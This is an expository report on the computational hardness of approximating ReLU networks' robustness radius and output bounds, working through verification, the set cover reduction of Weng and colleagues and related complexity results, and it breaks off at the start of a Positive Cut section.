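# How hard it is to approximate the robustness radius and output bounds of a neural network

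## The robustness radius, output bounds and what it means to approximate them

A neural network classifier turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into a decision. Since 2013 researchers have known that a very slight change to the input can flip that decision, and they call the altered input an adversarial example. Programs that search for adversarial examples, known as attacks, often find them, but when an attack finds nothing, an example may still exist. Verification tries to prove that no change up to a certain size can flip the decision. The size at which this stops being true is the network's robustness radius at that input. Computing the radius exactly is computationally hard, so the question is how closely a fast program can be guaranteed to approximate it.

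### ReLU networks and their radius

A ReLU network alternates two kinds of step. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every coordinate z by max(0, z). With input x and k rounds of this,

$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_i = \max(0,\; W_i h_{i-1} + b_i) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k, \qquad f(x) = W_{k+1} h_k + b_{k+1}.$$

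Each $h_i$ is a hidden layer, and the last map has no ReLU after it. In this report, depth means the number of hidden layers. Many papers also count the last map. For example, a "2-layer network" in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) has one hidden layer.

A unit is on at an input if the number inside its max is positive, and off otherwise. The network computes a single affine map on all inputs that produce the same on/off pattern across its units. Therefore f is continuous and piecewise linear, with one piece for each pattern that some input produces.

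To speak of a small change one needs a norm. The ℓ1 norm of a change adds up the absolute values of its coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, and the ℓ∞ norm is its largest coordinate in absolute value. The choice matters a good deal in high dimension. Shifting each of the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1. The ℓp ball of radius r around $x_0$ contains every input x with $\|x - x_0\|_p \le r$, and the robustness radius is

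$$r_0 = \inf\{\, \|\delta\|_p : \text{the decision at } x_0 + \delta \text{ differs from the decision at } x_0 \,\}.$$

Some papers call the same number the minimum adversarial distortion.

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to see this in numbers:

$$f(x) = 3 - \max(0,\, 2x - 2) - \max(0,\, -x).$$

Let the decision be "yes" where f(x) > 0 and "no" elsewhere, and let $x_0 = 0$. In one dimension all the norms agree, so the ball of radius r around $x_0$ is the interval from −r to r. The two units have four possible on/off patterns, but no input turns both on, which leaves three cases. Between 0 and 1 both units are off and f equals 3. Above 1 only the first unit is on, and f equals 5 − 2x, which reaches zero at 2.5. Below 0 only the second is on, and f equals 3 + x, which reaches zero at −3. The nearest input where the decision changes is 2.5, so $r_0 = 2.5$.

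A classifier with many classes has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output. For each other class, f is the predicted class's output minus that class's output, and this f has its own radius. The classifier's robustness radius is the smallest of these radii.

In principle, the same enumeration works for every ReLU network. For the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, each pattern gives a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear constraints), which a computer can solve in polynomial time. But a network with n hidden units has up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported in *Reluplex* that solvers which simply split into cases at every unit also run into this exponential growth in practice and can handle only very small networks.

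### From output bounds to a certified radius

An output bound is an upper or lower bound on f over a set of inputs, which here is a ball. On the interval from −2 to 2, the example network has a true minimum of 1, reached at both ends, and a maximum of 3. Any number up to 1 is a valid lower bound, and larger ones are better.

Output bounds can give a lower bound on the robustness radius. If f has a positive lower bound over the ball of radius R, then no input in the ball flips the decision, so $r_0$ is at least R, and R is called a certified radius.

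Here is a cheap way to get such a bound. Take the range of each hidden unit separately and assume the worst about all of them at once. On the interval from −r to r, with r at least 1, the first unit of the example outputs at most 2r − 2 and the second at most r, so

$$f(x) \ge 3 - (2r - 2) - r = 5 - 3r.$$

For r = 2 this gives −1, while the true minimum is 1. The bound is loose because it assumes that both units peak at the same input, but the first peaks at the right end of the interval and the second at the left end. The bound stays positive only while r is below 5/3, so the method certifies a radius of about 1.67, although the true radius is 2.5.

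A program that tests one ball in this way is called a verifier. It is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust. The calculation above is sound, but at radius 2 it fails to show that a safe ball is safe. A complete verifier always determines whether the ball is safe. Enumerating all the patterns gives a complete verifier, but it takes exponential time in the worst case.

Either sort of verifier tests one ball at a time, and bisection turns the tests into a radius, as Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. In the example, f(4) = −3, so the radius lies between 0 and 4. A complete verifier passes the ball of radius 2, fails 3, fails 2.5 and passes 2.25. Each test halves the remaining interval, so after ten tests its width is under 0.004. Each further binary digit of the radius takes one more test, so a fast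 exact test would give a fast way to compute the radius to any sensible precision, and vice versa.

With the fast sound verifier, verification fails at radius 2, passes at 1 and 1.5, and fails at 1.75, and the search converges to 5/3. Each pass still proves that the network is robust at that radius. After a failure the search tries a smaller ball, but the network may still be robust at the radius that failed, so the upper end of the interval is no longer an upper bound on $r_0$.

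### The approximation ratio and the gap problem

Weng and colleagues measure the quality of a certified radius r by the approximation ratio

$$\alpha = \frac{r_0}{r}.$$

The ratio is never below 1, and a ratio of 1 means the approximation is exact. In the example it is 2.5 divided by 5/3, or 1.5. A ratio measured on one input doesn't guarantee the same ratio on others. An α-approximation algorithm has to stay within the factor α on every network and every input, including those an adversary would choose. The factor may be a constant or, more leniently, grow with the number n of hidden units. For some restricted problems, semidefinite programs, which optimise over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, have a proven factor of this kind.

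One might hope that approximating the radius from above is easier than approximating it from below, since attacks are fast and each success gives an upper bound. With a guarantee, the two tasks are the same. Suppose an algorithm always returns a lower bound r with $r \le r_0 \le \alpha r$. Then αr is an upper bound, and it is at most $\alpha r_0$. Conversely, an upper bound u that always satisfies $r_0 \le u \le \alpha r_0$ becomes a certified lower bound on division by α. So an attack with a proven factor would double as a verifier with the same factor. Ordinary attacks have no proven factor, and dividing their result by 2 or by 10 certifies nothing. (There is a small asymmetry: a successful attack also produces the adversarial example itself, while multiplying a lower bound by α produces only a number.)

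Proofs that approximation is hard usually use a yes/no version of the problem. In the gap problem for a radius r and a factor α, every instance is guaranteed to satisfy either $r_0 \le r$ or $r_0 > \alpha r$, and the task is to decide which. Any α-approximation algorithm solves the gap problem, because it returns a lower bound L with $L \le r_0 \le \alpha L$, and comparing L with r distinguishes the two cases. If $r_0 \le r$, then $L \le r$, and if $r_0 > \alpha r$, then $\alpha L \ge r_0 > \alpha r$, so $L > r$. Therefore, if no fast algorithm solves the gap problem, no fast algorithm approximates the radius within α.

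Conversely, a program that solves the gap problem can be used to approximate $r_0$ with little loss. Its output may be arbitrary on networks that break the promise, but "large" at radius $r$ still implies $r_0 > r$, and "small" still implies $r_0 \le \alpha r$. Bisection over radii spaced by a factor of 1.01 finds two neighbouring radii where the output switches from "large" to "small", which together determine $r_0$ to within a factor of $1.01\alpha$.

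### Errors in the output are a different matter

A ratio is the natural measure of error for the radius, because a radius of zero means the same thing for every network. Outputs have no such fixed zero. Suppose that over some ball a network's output runs from −3 to 1, and a verifier computes 2 as an upper bound on the maximum. The ratio of the bound to the true maximum is 2, the additive error is 1, and the error relative to the range of the output is 1/4. If the computed bound shifts or scales with the output, adding 99 to the last bias changes only the ratio, to 1.01, and multiplying the last layer by 10 changes only the additive error, to 10.

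| | True range | Computed bound | Ratio | Additive error | Error relative to range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | −3 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Last bias raised by 99 | 96 to 100 | 101 | 1.01 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Last layer times 10 | −30 to 10 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.25 |

Shifting the output can make the ratio look excellent without making the verifier's bound any more informative, and rescaling the output can do the same for the additive error. Only the error in the last column is unaffected by both. A theorem about approximating outputs therefore means little until the reader knows which of the three errors it uses. The ratio is also useless when the true maximum is zero, because any finite factor then requires the exact value.

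Even a well-chosen output error does not translate into an error in the radius at any fixed rate. Take two networks of one input, both with $x_0 = 0$, whose decision flips when the output reaches 1:

$$g(x) = 100\max(0,\, x - 1), \qquad h(x) = 50\max(0,\, x) - 49.5\max(0,\, x - 0.01).$$

The functions g and h both reach 1 at x = 1.01, so both have a radius of 1.01. Suppose a verifier overestimates the maximum over every ball by exactly a factor of 2. It can then certify a ball only if the true maximum is below 1/2. The function g is flat up to 1 and then rises steeply, reaching 1/2 at 1.005, so its certified radius is off by half a percent. The function h rises to 1/2 within the first hundredth and then rises slowly, so its certified radius is 0.01, which is too small by a factor of 101. A steeper start would make that factor arbitrarily large, even though the output bound would still be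 off by exactly a factor of 2.

How well a loose output bound approximates the radius depends on how fast the true maximum grows between the radius where the bound no longer certifies the decision and the radius where the decision actually flips. Hardness results for output bounds and for the radius therefore need separate proofs, as do the positive results.

### P, NP and reductions

"Hard" has a technical meaning here. P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input. NP is the class of yes/no problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Checking a list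 of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation of every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for B then gives one for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. If P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. The standard starting point for reductions is 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula built from clauses such as "a or b or not c" can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

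To prove that approximation is hard, a reduction must preserve a gap between optima as well as the exact answer. Suppose it is NP-hard to tell instances of A with optimum at most k from those with optimum above αk. If a reduction maps the first kind to networks with $r_0 \le r$ and the second kind to networks with $r_0 > \alpha r$, then the gap problem for the radius is also NP-hard. Some reductions shrink the gap. If an optimum of k became a radius of 1 + k/1000, optima of 10 and 20 would become radii of 1.01 and 1.02. The exact optimum could still be recovered from the radius, but the factor of 2 would shrink to about 1.01. Weng and colleagues found a reduction that preserves the gap, and it shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the ℓ1 radius within a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n unless P = NP.

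### Exact verification is NP-complete

The exact problem came first. Katz and colleagues asked whether, for a given ReLU network and given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, some input satisfies them all, and they reduced 3SAT to this question. Each variable of the formula becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 − x for its negation. A clause with literals $q_1, q_2, q_3$ becomes

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

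which is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the values of the clauses, and the output constraint demands that the sum equal the number of clauses.

The result stands, but the original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*. One gap is that the 2017 construction fails to exclude all inputs other than 0 and 1. It requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a small ε, but x = 1/2 meets this requirement because it makes the expression 0. When all variables are 1/2, every clause evaluates to 1, so every formula looks satisfiable. Requiring the expression to equal ε would leave only 0 and 1.

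The other gap is in the easier half of the proof, membership in NP. Katz and colleagues used the satisfying input as the certificate but did not show that it can be written in polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLU units, which reduces the problem to a linear program. Their argument also shows that the problem is in P if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed constant, however many inputs there are. Without that limit, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

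Robustness is the opposite question, whether all inputs in a set X give outputs in a set Y. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) therefore call verification coNP-hard in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, and here an adversarial example is such a certificate. A polynomial-time algorithm for either question would also solve the other, with its two answers swapped.

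A complete verifier can still work on particular networks, because NP-completeness concerns the worst case and doesn't determine how often it occurs. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, splits on a unit only when it has to, and it proved properties of networks with 300 ReLU units from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. According to Weng and colleagues, Reluplex can take a few hours on a single data point for a network of that size.

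### What the hardness results assume

All of these results assume P ≠ NP, which nobody had proved by 3 December 2026, the date of Fortnow's post. Fortnow believes P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to a proof. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, was proved in November 2026. That theorem concerns circuits of additions and multiplications, and it leaves P versus NP open.

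Part of the literature on verification leans on a stronger assumption, which has turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, states that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on formulas with n variables. In late October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations with machine-checked proofs. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) even counts the satisfying assignments within that time. OpenAI's algorithm, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) sets out, takes time

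$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

for n variables and m clauses. A simpler refutation followed about a month later, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

This is still far slower than polynomial time, so it does not contradict P ≠ NP, and it gives no practical verifier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. But theorems that assumed ETH have lost their premise. One is a corollary by Weng and colleagues that ruled out certain subexponential algorithms for approximating the ℓ1 radius. Another is the finding in the 2026 zonotope paper by Froese and colleagues that enumerating a network's linear pieces is essentially the fastest way to verify it. The NP-hardness theorems in the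 same two papers still hold because they do not assume ETH.

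## The set cover proof that the radius is hard to approximate

Weng and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the ℓ1 radius within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n unless P = NP. The term ln is the natural logarithm, and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. They derive the theorem from set cover, a problem whose approximability researchers know almost exactly. The proof turns each instance of set cover into a network whose radius is a known multiple of the size of the smallest cover.

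From here on, n is the number of elements in the set cover instance and d is the number of sets. The theorem uses n for the number of neurons, and after the proof we check whether n can stand for both.

### Set cover and the greedy algorithm

A set cover instance consists of n elements and d sets that together contain all of them. The task is to choose as few of the sets as possible so that every element lies in at least one chosen set. A small instance will serve for the whole proof. It has the elements 1 to 6 and the sets

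$$A = \{1,2,3\}, \qquad B = \{4,5,6\}, \qquad C = \{1,2,4,5\}.$$

A and B together contain all six elements, and no single set does, so the smallest cover has 2 sets.

The greedy algorithm always picks the set with the most uncovered elements. Here it picks C first, which leaves 3 and 6 uncovered. No set contains both, so it also has to pick A and B, for a total of 3 sets.

Greedy can do worse than this, but not much worse than a logarithm. Suppose the smallest cover has k sets. At every step those k sets together contain all the uncovered elements, so one of them contains at least a fraction 1/k of what is left, and greedy picks a set at least as good. After s steps, therefore, the number of uncovered elements is at most

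$$n\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^s < n\, e^{-s/k}.$$

Once s reaches k ln n, this is below 1, so every element is covered. The greedy algorithm therefore uses at most k ln n + 1 sets, and its approximation ratio is at most 1 + ln n. UC Riverside's *Set Cover (unweighted version)* gives the same bound.

A finer analysis replaces n by the size b of the largest set. According to *Understanding Set Cover* (2012), greedy stays within the factor

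$$H_b = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1b.$$

In the example, b = 4 and $H_4 = 25/12$, or about 2.08, whereas 1 + ln 6 is about 2.79. The greedy algorithm used 3 sets, and 3 divided by 25/12 is 1.44, so every cover has at least 1.44 sets. Since a cover has a whole number of sets, this settles that the minimum is 2. The bound usually doesn't determine the minimum exactly.

### Why no fast algorithm does much better

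Successive papers showed that the greedy algorithm is close to the best possible. Lund and Yannakakis ruled out factors below a quarter of log₂ n, or about 0.36 ln n, assuming that not every NP problem has a quasi-polynomial algorithm. *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (Feige, 1998) raised the constant to its final value of 1 by showing that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves (1 − α) ln n for any fixed α > 0, unless every NP problem has an algorithm that takes only slightly more than polynomial time. Under the weaker assumption P ≠ NP, the largest factor ruled out was for years only about 0.2 ln n.

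Moshkovitz (2015), in *The Projection Games Conjecture and the NP-Hardness of ln n-Approximating Set-Cover*, redesigned Feige's reduction to run in polynomial time. The new reduction relied on a result that had not been proved when the conference version appeared. Dinur and Steurer (2013) proved it in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*. Together, the two papers show that approximating set cover within a factor of (1 − α) ln n is NP-hard for every α between 0 and 1.

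The logarithm comes from a simple gadget. Take a ground set U and split it at random into D equal parts. Then do this again, many times over, so that there are many different splits. The D parts of any one split cover U. But suppose that somebody picks every part from a different split. Each part misses a given element with probability 1 − 1/D, so ℓ such parts all miss it with probability

$$\left(1 - \tfrac1D\right)^{\ell} \approx e^{-\ell/D}.$$

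With |U| elements to cover, some element will probably stay uncovered until ℓ is about D ln |U|. Mixing the splits costs ln |U| times as many parts as sticking to one. (The actual proof uses an explicit construction with the same property, so nothing in it is random.)

The reduction uses this gadget to make a cover need more sets when labels disagree. From a logical formula it builds a label cover instance, a graph in which each left-hand vertex is assigned a label, and that label determines which label the vertex sends to each neighbouring right-hand vertex. If the formula is satisfiable, some assignment makes all the labels sent to each right-hand vertex agree. If it isn't, then under every assignment the labels sent to nearly every right-hand vertex are all different. Each right-hand vertex gets its own copy of U, with one split for each label. Each pair of a left-hand vertex and a label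 becomes a set, which contains one part from each neighbour's copy of U, taken from the split for the label sent to that neighbour. When the labels agree, the chosen parts at each right-hand vertex form a complete split, so one set per left-hand vertex is enough. When they disagree, the cover needs almost ln |U| times as many sets. Moshkovitz makes |U| far larger than the number of copies, so ln |U| is nearly the logarithm of the total number of elements.

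Dinur and Steurer prove that for each fixed α > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates set cover within (1 − α) ln n, and this result carries over to the radius. Weng and colleagues' abstract gives the case α = 0.01, which is 0.99 ln n. A theorem that no algorithm achieves (1 − o(1)) ln n would be false for set cover, because the greedy algorithm does. Moshkovitz reports an analysis by Slavík that puts greedy's ratio at ln n − ln ln n + O(1), which has that form. *Tighter inapproximability for set cover* (2016) narrows the remaining gap by ruling out ln n − c ln ln n for some constant c. It assumes the refuted ETH, but the instances in its proof have about $e^{\sqrt{n}}$ elements for a formula of size n, so it would be enough to assume that satisfiability takes more than $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$ time.

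### A network for inputs of 0 and 1

Weng and colleagues first consider the simpler case of networks whose inputs can only be 0 or 1. The network has one input $u_j$ for each set $S_j$, and $u_j = 1$ means the set is chosen. The starting input is all zeros, so the ℓ1 norm of a change to it is the number of chosen sets.

Each element i gets a unit of the kind that Katz and colleagues used for the clauses of a formula:

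$$v_i = 1 - \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{j:\, i \in S_j} u_j\Big).$$

It equals 1 if some chosen set contains i, and 0 otherwise. The output is

$$F = \max(0,\; v_1 + \dots + v_n - n + 1),$$

which is 1 if every $v_i$ is 1, and 0 if even one of them is 0. The decision is "yes" where F > 0, so it flips exactly when the chosen sets form a cover. The smallest change that flips it is the smallest cover. In the example that is the input (1, 1, 0), which chooses A and B and has size 2.

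### Why fractions break it

A real network accepts fractions as inputs, and then this construction no longer works. On real inputs, F is positive exactly when the total shortfall is below 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{j:\, i \in S_j} u_j\Big) < 1.$$

When all three inputs in the example are 1/2, elements 1, 2, 4 and 5 are fully covered because each lies in two sets. Elements 3 and 6 lie in one set each, so they are half covered. The total shortfall is exactly 1, and any small increase in the input for A makes F positive. So a change barely larger than 3/2 flips the decision, although every cover has at least 2 sets.

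No smaller change will do. If we drop the elements 2 and 5 from the sum, it can only get smaller, and the other four terms give

$$\text{shortfall} \;\ge\; (1 - u_A - u_C) + (1 - u_A) + (1 - u_B - u_C) + (1 - u_B) \;=\; 4 - 2(u_A + u_B + u_C).$$

The shortfall is below 1 only if the inputs add up to more than 3/2, so the radius of this network on real inputs is 3/2.

The problem extends beyond the wrong number in one example. The shortfall is a convex function of the inputs, so finding the smallest change that lowers it to 1 is a linear program. This network's radius over real inputs is therefore easy to compute exactly for any number of sets and elements, so the network cannot be used to prove a hardness result there.

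The linear program finds something closely related to a fractional cover, in which one may choose part of a set as long as the parts add up to at least 1 at every element. A fractional cover has no shortfall, so the radius is never larger than the smallest fractional cover. In the example, the smallest fractional cover still has size 2, because only A contains 3 and only B contains 6. The drop to 3/2 comes from the shortfall that the output unit allows. In other instances, the smallest fractional cover is much smaller than any cover made of whole sets. *Understanding Set Cover* gives the ratio between the two as at least (1 − o(1)) ln n in the worst case, which is the entire gap on which the hardness of set cover depends.

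### Threshold units

The repair is to make partly chosen sets worthless. Where Katz and colleagues tried to forbid fractional inputs, Weng and colleagues allow them but arrange that a set counts only if its input is close to 1. With δ = 1/d, each input passes through

$$t_j = -\max(0,\; \delta - u_j) + \max(0,\; u_j - 1 + \delta).$$

As $u_j$ goes from 0 to δ, $t_j$ rises from −δ to 0. It stays at 0 until $u_j$ reaches 1 − δ, and then it rises again to δ at $u_j = 1$. So $t_j$ is positive only when $u_j$ is above 1 − 1/d. Each element then takes the best value among the sets that contain it, and the output is the worst value among the elements:

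$$v_i = \max_{j:\, i \in S_j} t_j, \qquad F = \min_{i} v_i.$$

At the all-zero input every $t_j$ is −δ, so F = −δ and the decision is "no". F is positive exactly when every element lies in some set whose input is above 1 − 1/d. Because of the maximum, two half-chosen sets no longer add up to a whole one. The minimum keeps F from being positive if even one element is uncovered.

The example has three sets, so the threshold is at 2/3. A few inputs show how the two networks differ:

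| Inputs for A, B, C | ℓ1 size of the change | F, Boolean network | F, threshold network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.5 | 1.52 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |

The input in the third row flips the Boolean network's output without properly choosing any set. The threshold network's output stays at 0 in that row and flips in the second row, where the inputs above 2/3 are those of A and B, which form a set cover.

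### Completeness, soundness and the exact radius

A reduction of this kind requires proving completeness, which means that a small cover gives a small adversarial change, and soundness, which means that if every cover is large, so is every adversarial change.

To prove completeness, suppose some cover has at most r sets. Setting their inputs to 1 and all others to 0 makes every $v_i$ equal δ, so F = δ > 0, and the change has size at most r.

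For soundness, suppose every cover has more than αr sets, and take any input y with coordinates between 0 and 1 and F(y) > 0. Let Q be the collection of sets whose coordinate in y is above 1 − 1/d. Since F(y) > 0, every element lies in a set from Q, so Q is a cover and has more than αr members. Each member adds more than 1 − 1/d to the size of y, so the size of y is more than αr(1 − 1/d). Hence no change of size αr(1 − 1/d) or less flips the decision.

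Weng and colleagues don't cover inputs below 0 or above 1, though their definition of the problem allows them. The proof still works for these inputs. If $u_j$ is negative, $t_j$ is below −δ, so the set is even further from counting, and $|u_j|$ still adds to the size of the change. If $u_j$ is above 1, the set counts, but a smaller change, with $u_j$ just above 1 − 1/d, would also have made it count. As long as there are at least two sets, $t_j$ is positive exactly when $u_j$ is above 1 − 1/d, for any real $u_j$, and the soundness argument applies unchanged.

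The two claims don't quite meet. Completeness has r where soundness has αr(1 − 1/d), so the gap shrinks from α to α(1 − 1/d). That loss disappears as d grows, but it is also unnecessary, because the inputs of a cover need not go all the way to 1. Values slightly above 1 − 1/d are enough. If k is the size of the smallest cover, a smallest cover then gives adversarial changes of size as close to (1 − 1/d)k as one likes, while the soundness argument shows that every adversarial change is larger than this. So the radius is exactly

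$$r_0 = \left(1 - \frac1d\right) k.$$

The reduction preserves ratios perfectly. Nothing depends on the choice of 1/d either: with a threshold at 1/2, the radius would be k/2.

In the example, d = 3 and k = 2, so the radius is 4/3. Greedy's cover of 3 sets gives an upper bound of 3 × 2/3 = 2. Greedy is off by at most a factor of 25/12 here, so dividing the upper bound by 25/12 gives a certified radius of 0.96, with an approximation ratio of 1.39. Greedy is therefore a fast and sound verifier on networks built this way, with a proven factor of $H_b$. It has no such guarantee for ReLU networks in general, since they may have no sets to choose from.

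Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm approximated the ℓ1 radius within a factor of (1 − α) ln n. Given a set cover instance, one could build the threshold network, run the algorithm on it and multiply the result by d/(d − 1). This would give the size of the smallest cover within the same factor, without necessarily finding the cover. Estimating the size this closely is already NP-hard, because Dinur and Steurer's reduction creates a gap in the size itself, so approximating the radius this closely is NP-hard too.

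The ℓ1 norm is essential here because each chosen set adds to it separately. In the ℓ∞ norm, a perturbation that chooses every set is no larger than one that chooses a single set, and the radius of the threshold network would be 1 − 1/d whatever the sets are. Proofs for other norms need different networks.

The theorem implies that, if P ≠ NP, then for every fast, sound verifier and every α > 0 there are networks where the largest ℓ1 radius the verifier certifies is too small by a factor of more than (1 − α) ln n. This applies to Fast-Lin, the fast algorithm that Weng and colleagues present in the same paper, and to any fast, sound successor. But ln n grows slowly. It is 9.2 when n is 10,000 and 27.6 when n is a trillion. The theorem rules out every constant factor, but to rule out a factor of 100 it needs instances with more than $e^{100}$ elements, or about 10⁴³, and nobody will build a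 network that large. A proof that approximation is hard by a large factor at realistic sizes would have to start from something other than set cover.

### What n counts

Weng and colleagues state the theorem for a network with n neurons, but their proof takes n from set cover, where it is the number of elements. For the Boolean network the two nearly coincide, since it has one ReLU unit per element and one at the output. The threshold network is larger. Each $t_j$ takes two ReLU units, and the maxima and minima are not ReLU units at all, so one has to build them. The maximum of two numbers is

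$$\max(a, b) = \max(0,\, a - b) + \max(0,\, b) - \max(0,\, -b),$$

which takes three units, and a minimum takes three as well. For more than two numbers one compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, with a new hidden layer for each round. Any number without a partner in some round needs two units to carry it to the next layer.

The example instance has six elements. Its network uses 6 ReLU units for the thresholds, 16 for the maxima and 17 for the minima, a total of 39 in five hidden layers. In general, the number m of ReLU units can be as large as a constant times nd.

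Whether this weakens the theorem depends on how many sets the hard instances have. If we knew only that d is at most n², then m could be around n³, ln m would be three times ln n, and the factor would shrink to a third when measured in neurons. Dinur and Steurer's statement of their result doesn't settle the question, because it defines n as "the size of the instance", which could include the sets. Melder (2021), in *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results*, states the same threshold with n as the number of elements, and so does Moshkovitz, who calculates the factor in the proof from the number of elements alone.

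The answer is in the details of Dinur and Steurer's construction. Let $n_1$ be the size of their label cover puzzle. Each right-hand vertex has its own ground set of $n_1^D$ elements, where D is a constant proportional to 1/α, and there are at most $n_1$ such vertices. The size that they calculate, at most $n_1^{D+1}$, is therefore the number of elements. The sets correspond to pairs of a left-hand vertex and a label, so there are at most about $n_1^2$ of them. Hence

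$$d \le n^{2/D}, \qquad m \le \text{constant} \cdot n^{1 + 2/D}, \qquad \ln m \le \left(1 + \tfrac2D\right)\ln n + \text{constant}.$$

For example, if D = 100, there are at most $n^{0.02}$ sets, and ln m exceeds ln n by about 2 per cent. D grows as α shrinks, so this loss can be made arbitrarily small. The hardness factor is therefore still (1 − ε) ln m for every fixed ε > 0, where m is the total number of neurons. The theorem is correct as Weng and colleagues state it, including the 0.99 in the abstract, although their proof skips this step.

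A smaller network gives the same result. It keeps only the second half of the threshold unit, $s_j = \max(0,\, u_j - 1 + 1/d)$, and defines $v_i$ as the sum of the $s_j$ over the sets that contain i, instead of the maximum. Fractions now cause no problem, because a set below the threshold contributes exactly 0. The sum needs no units because it is part of an affine map, and each minimum needs only two because none of the $v_i$ is negative. The radius is still (1 − 1/d)k, but the network needs only d units for the thresholds and roughly 2n for the minima. In the example, that makes 14 units instead of 39.

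### Slower algorithms

Weng and colleagues also use set cover to rule out some algorithms that take longer than polynomial time. They prove as a corollary that, under ETH, there is a fixed c between 0 and 1 such that no algorithm with running time $2^{o(n^c)}$ approximates the ℓ1 radius within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n.

For set cover, the exponent in the running time depends on the approximation factor. An earlier algorithm achieves the factor (1 − γ) ln n in time $\exp(O(n^\gamma))$ for any γ between 0 and 1. Cygan, Halldórsson and Kortsarz (2020), in *Tight Bounds on Subexponential Time Approximation of Set Cover and Related Problems*, prove that under ETH no algorithm achieves this factor in time $\exp(n^{\gamma - \delta})$ for any δ > 0. For any fixed c, setting γ = c/2 therefore gives a set cover algorithm that is faster than $2^{n^c}$ and beats ln n by a constant fraction. So a proof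 that uses set cover can provide an exponent for each factor, but not a single exponent that holds for all factors.

The running time rises steeply as the guarantee improves. For a million elements, $n^\gamma$ is about 4 when γ = 0.1, so reducing greedy's guarantee by a tenth may take little time, depending on the constant hidden in the O. Halving the guarantee means γ = 1/2, which makes $n^\gamma$ 1,000, and a running time on the order of $e^{1000}$ is infeasible.

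Most of the corollary's content survives the refutation of ETH. Cygan and colleagues point out that their argument needs only the weaker assumption that, for some ζ > 0, no algorithm solves 3SAT in time $\exp(n^{1-\zeta})$. OpenAI's algorithm for 3SAT is too slow to refute this assumption, since for every ζ > 0 its exponent exceeds $n^{1-\zeta}$ when n is large. Dinur and Steurer assume even less, namely that some NP problem cannot be solved in time $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, and derive that approximating set cover within a factor of (1 − α) ln n takes time $2^{n^{\Theta(\alpha)}}$.

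Dinur and Steurer's version is more useful for networks. Cygan and colleagues' instances have more than polynomially many sets, and the resulting networks have one input for each set. Their neurons therefore far outnumber the elements, so a factor of ln n is weak as a function of the number of neurons. Dinur and Steurer's instances have few sets, and the count of neurons above applies to them unchanged. Under their assumption, for every α > 0 there is an exponent c > 0, roughly proportional to α, such that no algorithm with running time $2^{m^c}$ approximates the ℓ1 radius of networks with m neurons within a factor of (1 − α) ln m.

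## Why the largest output of a network cannot be approximated

The largest output of a network over a box of inputs is even harder to approximate than the ℓ1 radius. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within any factor, even for networks with one hidden layer. The proof is shorter than the one from set cover, but it uses networks whose largest output may be exactly zero, and changing the last bias shifts that value. It therefore matters how much of the hardness remains when errors are measured relative to the range of the output, which does not depend on that bias.

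### Positive Cut

A cut divides the vertices of a graph into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between them. Positive Cut is the problem of deciding whether a graph with integer edge weights, some of them negative, has a cut of positive weight.

Take a triangle with weight 1 on edge 12 and weight −2 on each of the edges 13 and 23. Every cut separates one vertex from the other two:

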